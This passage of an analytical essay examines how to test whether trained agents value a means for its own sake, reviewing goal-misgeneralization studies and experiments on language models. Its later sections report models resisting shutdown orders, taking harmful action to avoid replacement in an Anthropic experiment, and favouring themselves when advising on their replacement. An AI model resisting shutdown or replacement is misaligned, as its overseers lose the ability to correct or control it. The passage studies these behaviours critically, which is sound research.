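The tester could train a third group of networks only on the goal but include many grids without a door, where fetching the useless key loses points. We could be more confident that these networks value the key only as a means. But unlike the agent under test, they would have practised noticing missing doors, so they would probably persist less than a comparable agent with an instrumental value. Their rate of persistence is therefore likely too low, and the rate in the group without this practice may be too high. If the rates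 were 2% and 18%, the rate the tester needs would probably lie between them.

Reference agents can also show whether the tester reads the results fairly. A colleague could hide which network belongs to which group and ask the tester to sort them. If the tester sorts them poorly, there is little reason to trust their verdict on an agent whose training they know less about.

### Recalculating the odds

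The earlier illustration ended with a probability of 0.83, on the assumption that all the checks together left only a 5% chance that an agent with an instrumental value would persist. It is more realistic to suppose that each check is imperfect. Say there is still a 5% chance of a false belief, a 5% chance of slow fading, a 5% chance that the agent hasn't properly tried the alternative and a 5% chance that it is keeping the key in reserve. If these are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes the agent persist is:

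1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185

An agent with a terminal value still persists 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.185, or about 5.1. With the same prior probability of 0.2, the posterior is 0.56. Out of a thousand agents, 190 with a terminal value would persist, as would about 148 without one. An agent that persists in a careful test is therefore only slightly more likely than not to have a terminal value.

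If the agent persists in a second, independent and equally good test, the tester can multiply the odds by 5.1 again, and the probability rises to 0.87. But the two tests are unlikely to be independent, just as repeated runs of one test aren't. The agent may still hold the same false belief in the second test, and a tester who overlooked another end the means serves will probably overlook it again.

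The table gives the result for different degrees of dependence. If an agent has a terminal value and persisted in the first test, its assumed chance of persisting in the second is 95%.

| Chance that an agent with an instrumental value persists again, having persisted once | Probability of a terminal value after both tests |
|---|---|
| 18.5% (independent) | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.56 |

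In the last row, the second test adds nothing. To make the tests more independent, the tester can use a different withdrawal the second time. After removing the door in the first test, the tester might put it back and teach the agent to avoid the goal square. The agent would then have no reason to fetch the key because of doubt about the door, since it wouldn't want to get through. But if the agent goes to the key's corner to escape a hazard, it will go there in both tests.

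Testing a second network with the same training is also useful because it shows whether that kind of training tends to produce agents that persist, but it doesn't show why the original agent persisted.

### Three objections

One objection is that the checks may change the values they are meant to measure. For example, forced trips through the doorway may weaken a terminal value. Using copies with learning switched off won't always prevent this, because the agent may need new experience to meet a condition, and the copy that gains it must also take the final test.

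The tester can partly answer this by putting reference agents, networks trained with a bonus for the key, through the same forced trips. If 94% of them still fetch the key, the trips evidently don't destroy most terminal values of that strength. If only 40% do, an agent that stops may have lost a terminal value because of the trips. People are harder to test this way because we can't copy them or train them from scratch, though we can randomly assign only some of them to go through the checks.

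No real test meets every condition. A belief is never completely certain, an estimate may still be fading very slowly, and nobody can list every possible second end. But the more nearly a test meets the conditions, the more its result should count, and the same arithmetic shows roughly how much each missing check would lower the posterior. If the tester cut the other three chances to 5% but didn't check for a reserve, leaving that chance at 15%, the posterior would be 0.47 instead of 0.56. If the tester checked everything except the agent's beliefs, leaving the chance of a false belief at 30%, it would be 0.37. On these figures, a tester who has time for only some of the checks should include the check on beliefs.

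The sceptic is right that explanations missing from the list are a problem. A further 10% chance that an agent persists for some reason nobody has thought of would by itself lower the posterior from 0.56 to 0.47. Testers should therefore report which conditions they checked and how well, so that others can judge what remains.

An agent may give up something it values for its own sake because getting it would waste too many points, so giving up doesn't prove that the value was instrumental. The tester should therefore vary how many points the detour wastes. If an agent fetches the key when the detour wastes 2 points but not when it wastes 4, and the other explanations don't apply, it values the key for its own sake at between 2 and 4 points. If it refuses even the smallest detour, any terminal value it places on the key must be very small.

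A tester can detect weaker terminal values by using detours that lose the agent fewer points, but the other explanations then become harder to rule out. Halving the loss from 4 points to 2 also halves the doubt that would justify the detour, from 4% to 2%. The tester therefore has to measure the agent's beliefs more precisely.

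## Tests on trained AI agents, judged by these conditions

Most published tests on AI agents apply the persistence criterion in its simple form. Few were designed to prove that the means has become a terminal value, so leaving out checks that only that conclusion needs is not a flaw. But readers can easily take the results as evidence for that conclusion, and the seven conditions help to judge how far each result would support it.

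### More keys than chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network agent to play a maze game with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent is rewarded for opening chests but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so at least half the keys were useless.

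The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to pick up the keys it had already collected, which were displayed in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They think the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible and to visit a chest now and then. They call such errors *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

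That is a fair description of what the agent did, but most of the rival explanations predict the same behaviour. In training, a spare key always opened another chest later, so an agent that wanted only open chests had good reason to collect extras. The agent also couldn't notice that this had changed, even after five keys had achieved nothing, because it did no learning during the test and its network has no memory of earlier frames. Training discounts a reward by 0.1% for each step of delay, so a 20-step trip for a useless key reduces the value of the next chest's reward by only about 2%.

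The experiment does count against one explanation, that the agent was repeating a fixed sequence of moves. The game generates new mazes, so the agent must have reached the keys by routes it had never used.

A network's own estimate of what a key is worth may not settle the question, because the part of the network that chooses moves may be pursuing something else. Networks of this kind have a "critic", which estimates values, and an "actor", which chooses moves and learns from the critic. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained one on a game in which a coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The critic came to give high values to the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it all 114 times, leaving behind the spot that the critic rated highest.

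### Shields, guides and needless questions

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which the means has a more noticeable downside. A 14-by-14 grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point if a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn no points, and they are useless once the last monster is gone.

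The researchers trained different agents on runs of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on runs of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents with the shortest training runs had rarely seen the grid without them. In the long test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, went on gathering shields, and collected fewer apples as a result. Once the monsters had gone, the agents trained on longer runs picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

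The lost apples make this better evidence than the surplus keys. But an agent that has rarely seen the grid without monsters may well expect more of them and keep shields in reserve. The agent can hold at most ten shields, so a simple test is whether it goes out of its way for an eleventh. If it did, keeping a reserve would be a poor explanation.

Shah and colleagues define an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if we can view the agent as performing that task well. The agent need not desire the goal or represent it internally, so an agent acting purely from habit can have "collect shields" as its goal. The researchers don't claim that these agents wanted shields for their own sake.

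In another of the researchers' examples, an agent in a simulated 3D world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When the researchers substituted a guide that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept losing points. It could observe those losses, so unlike the key collector, it had evidence during the run that its method had stopped working. But it didn't try another order. Copying the guide had worked throughout training, so the agent may never have learned to treat lost points as a sign of a bad guide.

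The other example is a language model, Gopher. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, and in each one the computer asked for the values of two unknown letters before it answered. Given 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was before giving the answer. Asking questions had been a means of getting missing numbers, and Gopher kept doing it when no number was missing. Every example in the prompt included a question, so copying the pattern is enough to explain this, and hardly anyone would conclude that Gopher valued questions for their own sake.

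### Training on levels that separate the goals

In both the key and shield games, agents did well in training because they rarely or never met situations where pursuing the wrong goal greatly hurt their performance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes to fix this by finding such situations and training agents on more of them.

*Regret* is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. An agent that always fetches the key has a regret of 0 when the door is there and 4 when it isn't. The method adds a second program that searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Grids without a door may be too rare in ordinary training to train the agent out of always fetching the key, but this program would keep selecting them. The average regret would then rise towards 4 until the agent learned to leave the key.

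Two theorems compare the approaches. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and ordinary training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average. If at most 2% of the training levels distinguish the true goal from a *proxy goal* (one that usually calls for the same behaviour), this can produce an agent that pursues only the proxy. If training instead brings the agent's worst-case regret within 0.02 of the minimum, the agent's average score is within 0.02 of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

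One experiment used a version of the keys and chests game in which most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents kept collecting more keys than they needed unless about 10% of the training levels resembled the test. In a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

The best regret-based method worked in all three games tested, even when only one original training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But it relied on knowing the best possible score for each level, which a trainer usually doesn't know. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own best results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. Agents seldom score well by chance in a maze with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better they could have scored.

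These results show that persistence depends heavily on what the agent encountered in training. They don't explain why the agents over-collected keys, because extra training can remove a wasteful routine whatever its cause. A tester could still use the method to search for grids where a trained agent loses most by fetching the key, and to produce reference agents with plenty of practice at noticing missing doors.

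### A useless key in plain view

Arghal and colleagues ran the test closest to the key example. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, which needed no training in the grid. Before each move, the model received the whole grid as text. In the prompt, they told it that a key can unlock doors and that it should reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

The researchers ran 100 trials with a locked door in the way. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its moves were the best available. They then removed the door and ran the test again:

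| Result | With the door | Without the door |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Best available moves | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17% |
| Mistaken moves that went towards the key | not applicable | 75% |

This design avoids several problems of the older games. The model could see that there was no door, and it didn't need to explore to find the shortest route. Each run was also a separate task, so there was no later door to save the key for.

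But 17% is a low rate of persistence. This model would count as having stopped under the threshold suggested earlier for the key agent, which was fetching the key in at least half of the first 20 runs. If it wanted the key more than it minded a few extra steps, it should have taken the key nearly every time. The 17% looks more like an occasional lapse, or a weak attraction that sometimes outweighs the extra steps. The estimate is also rough, since with 100 independent runs the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 26%.

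The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Arghal and colleagues take it as a sign that the key distracted the model even when the model didn't collect it. But they score each move from the square where the model stands at the time, so in a trip to the key, the steps out count as mistakes and the steps back count as correct. Suppose each of the 17 trips took three mistaken steps towards the key, 51 in all, and the model made 17 other mistakes. Then 75% of its mistakes would be steps towards the key even if the key had no effect in the other 83 runs. A few bad runs among many nearly perfect ones would also explain why the share of best moves varied much more between runs without the door (a standard deviation of 11.1 points, against 3.2 with it).

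The prompt may have given the model another reason to fetch the key. It included an emphatic reminder that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door, and a worked example with both a key and a door. A model that misread these could treat fetching the key as part of the task. To check, a tester could cut everything about doors from the prompt and see whether the model fetches the key less often. It is also uncertain how much of a drawback the detour was, because the model was instructed to save steps but lost no points for taking extra ones.

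### When the key costs nothing

In another grid, Arghal and colleagues offered two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, four times the rate in the grid without a door. But this is weaker evidence of a terminal value, because the route with the key was no longer than the other.

When a detour to the key carries no penalty, even a slight chance that a door will appear justifies it. An agent that wants only the goal might take the key's route for that reason, because the prompt mentioned keys, or because it has to choose a route and the key makes that one stand out. An agent that wanted the key for its own sake would take the same route, so the choice is little help in telling the two apart. Even if the alternative is an agent that picks its route by coin toss, a single trip along the key's route favors the hypothesis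 that the agent wants the key for its own sake by a likelihood ratio of at most 2.

It is also unclear how much of the 67.3% is due to the key. If the model had no preference between the routes, a result this far above half would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. But the model may have favoured that side of the grid even without the key. The researchers ran the same grid without a key as a control, but they don't report how often the model took the same route there. They report instead that paths with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average. This doesn't isolate the key's effect, because the model picks its moves partly at random, so two runs on the same empty grid would also differ.

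The key did not clearly harm performance either. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the attraction comes from the model's training. Text about games often links keys with progress, and the model may not always suppress that association in favour of the goal in its prompt. If they are right, the attraction is closer to a learned value left over from other settings than to a terminal value. They didn't test the conjecture, but a tester could replace the key with an object without that association, such as a sock, and compare the rates. A lower rate for the sock would show that the attraction is to keys in particular, but not whether the model pursues keys as a means or for their own sake.

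### What the probes of internal beliefs add

A false belief about the door could also explain the 17%. To look for beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers meant to read information from a network's internal activity. But they trained and tested the probes on ordinary grids, to find the agent, the goal, walls and open squares. The probes had no label for a key or a door, so they can't show whether the model represented a door when it fetched the key.

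They do suggest how well such a check might work. The probes identified about 75% of squares correctly before the model reasoned about its move, but only 60% afterward. This drop is a drawback for a tester, who most wants to know what the model believes when it makes its choice.

Another set of probes, meant to detect the model's plans, predicted its next move 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, but even the best of them predicted the next five moves in only 7.3% of cases. This accuracy is too low to show that the model is setting out for a key several steps away.

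The researchers also checked whether altering the activity would change the move. Altering a single layer of the network had no effect in any of 456 attempts, while altering all the layers together always worked. So a tester can probably confirm that the model uses what it represents about the grid, but can't learn much from such a broad change about which belief mattered. A sensible next step would be to add labels for keys and doors, then compare runs where the model took the key with runs where it didn't. If the probes found a phantom door mainly when the model took the key, a false belief would be the likely cause.

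### Orders to shut down

Other tests concern a model's continued operation. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* mentions that Schlatter and colleagues (2025) reported that some language models resisted being shut down, and that critics replied that conflicting instructions might be the cause.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested that explanation, mainly on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partway through a series of maths problems, a message told the model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. If it complied, it couldn't finish the task. The researchers varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times:

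| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Order to shut down comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Any other action, even a harmless one, counted as not complying. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. With no failures in 1,000 independent runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

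The researchers concluded that the model had been trying to finish its task and didn't know which instruction took priority. This is a good example of naming a second end and then removing it. If the model kept running only to complete the maths, it should comply once the maths no longer matters, and it did. It may also have been confused about the shutdown message. In a third of the runs where it didn't comply at once, the model wondered in its written reasoning whether the message was part of the puzzle. After an advance warning, there were fewer such runs, but it wondered this in 89% of them.

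The result doesn't rule out a weak terminal value. A model that valued its own operation a little, but obedience more, would comply in all three of the last versions. The researchers allow for such a mild preference, and the group that first reported the resistance found that its own clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. The choice described earlier, between stopping for a small reward and staying on with nothing to do, would be a better test of a weak preference.

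In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that the instrumental tendency remains. The model can still see that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning only in this one case. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful thing that would help with some task. The critic added that because staying in operation helps with nearly any goal, a model could reach this conclusion anew in each conversation, without any lasting wish to survive. One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters a lot in practice, because people can control a goal that comes from the prompt by changing the prompt. The two disagree about the danger, but neither treats the original resistance as good evidence that the models value survival for its own sake.

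The results of an Anthropic experiment are harder to explain by an unfinished task. Anthropic told models that they would be replaced by a model with exactly the same goals and better performance, and most of them still took harmful action to prevent it. A model that wanted to keep operating only so that its goals would be met should have accepted the replacement. But some models doubted the description of the replacement, and others reasoned that losing them must be bad for the company. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including distrust of the set-up.

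### Advice about a replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* measures a similar tendency on a larger scale, with 23 models and 1,000 generated scenarios. Each scenario gives test scores for a system in use and a possible replacement, which scores up to 5 percentage points higher on average. The model is asked twice whether to replace the old system, first as the old system and then as the new one. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

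The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Random answering is unlikely to explain the moderate scores. It would produce a rate of 25%, but it would produce the opposite reversal, in which the model argues against itself in both roles, just as often, and that was extremely rare.

A control in which models judged the same scores from an outsider's position helps show where the inconsistency comes from. As outsiders, models tended to keep the old system if the improvement was small and replace it if the improvement was larger. Models playing the new system mostly agreed with the outsiders. The models with the highest rates differed from the outsiders when they played the old system. In that role they often cited the costs and risks of switching, but they dismissed the same concerns when they played the new system.

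The study interprets the results as a bias towards self-preservation, though it also states that the rate measures choices and not motives. The main rival explanation is that the models were playing a role and, like a lawyer arguing for a client, may not have cared about the outcome. The outsider had neither an assigned identity nor a stake in the result, so the comparison can't show whether the identity or the stake mattered. A further control could give the model a side without putting its survival at stake, for example by making it the manager who had bought the old system. If its advice was just as lopsided, self-preservation would be a poor explanation. The models also gave up nothing by recommending themselves.

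Changes to the prompt give mixed evidence. The study tried several on two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't:

| Added to the prompt | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

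The study interprets the remaining 32.1% as a sign of a robust drive that competes with instructions. But the version that reasons almost always followed the same instruction, so the other version may simply have been worse at applying it. More reasoning also helped GPT-OSS-20B, whose rate fell from 69.8% at the low reasoning setting to 37.9% at the high one. Arghal and colleagues ran that model at the low setting, so more reasoning might reduce its trips to the key as well. But the reasoning version of Qwen also improved when it learned it was being evaluated, so some of its consistency may come from guessing what the tester wants.

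A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either. When the researchers used real benchmark results and real model names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including some with worse scores.

### The studies against the conditions

In the table, "yes" means that the study met the condition, "partly" that it went some way towards it, and "no" that it failed the condition or didn't check it. GPT-OSS-20B gets "partly" for trying the alternative because it left the key behind in most runs, but in the other runs it couldn't remember having done so. The shutdown test gets "yes" for second ends because the researchers identified one, the unfinished task, and removed it. The regret-based training method isn't included because it is meant to change agents, not to find out what they want.

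| Study | Knows the means is useless | Enough experience | Tried the alternative | No future use | No second end | Real cost | New route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus keys, Langosco and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Shields without monsters, Shah and colleagues | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Misleading guide, Shah and colleagues | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
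| Key without a door, Arghal and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Key on one of two equal routes, Arghal and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shutdown during a maths task, Google DeepMind | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Advice about a replacement, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
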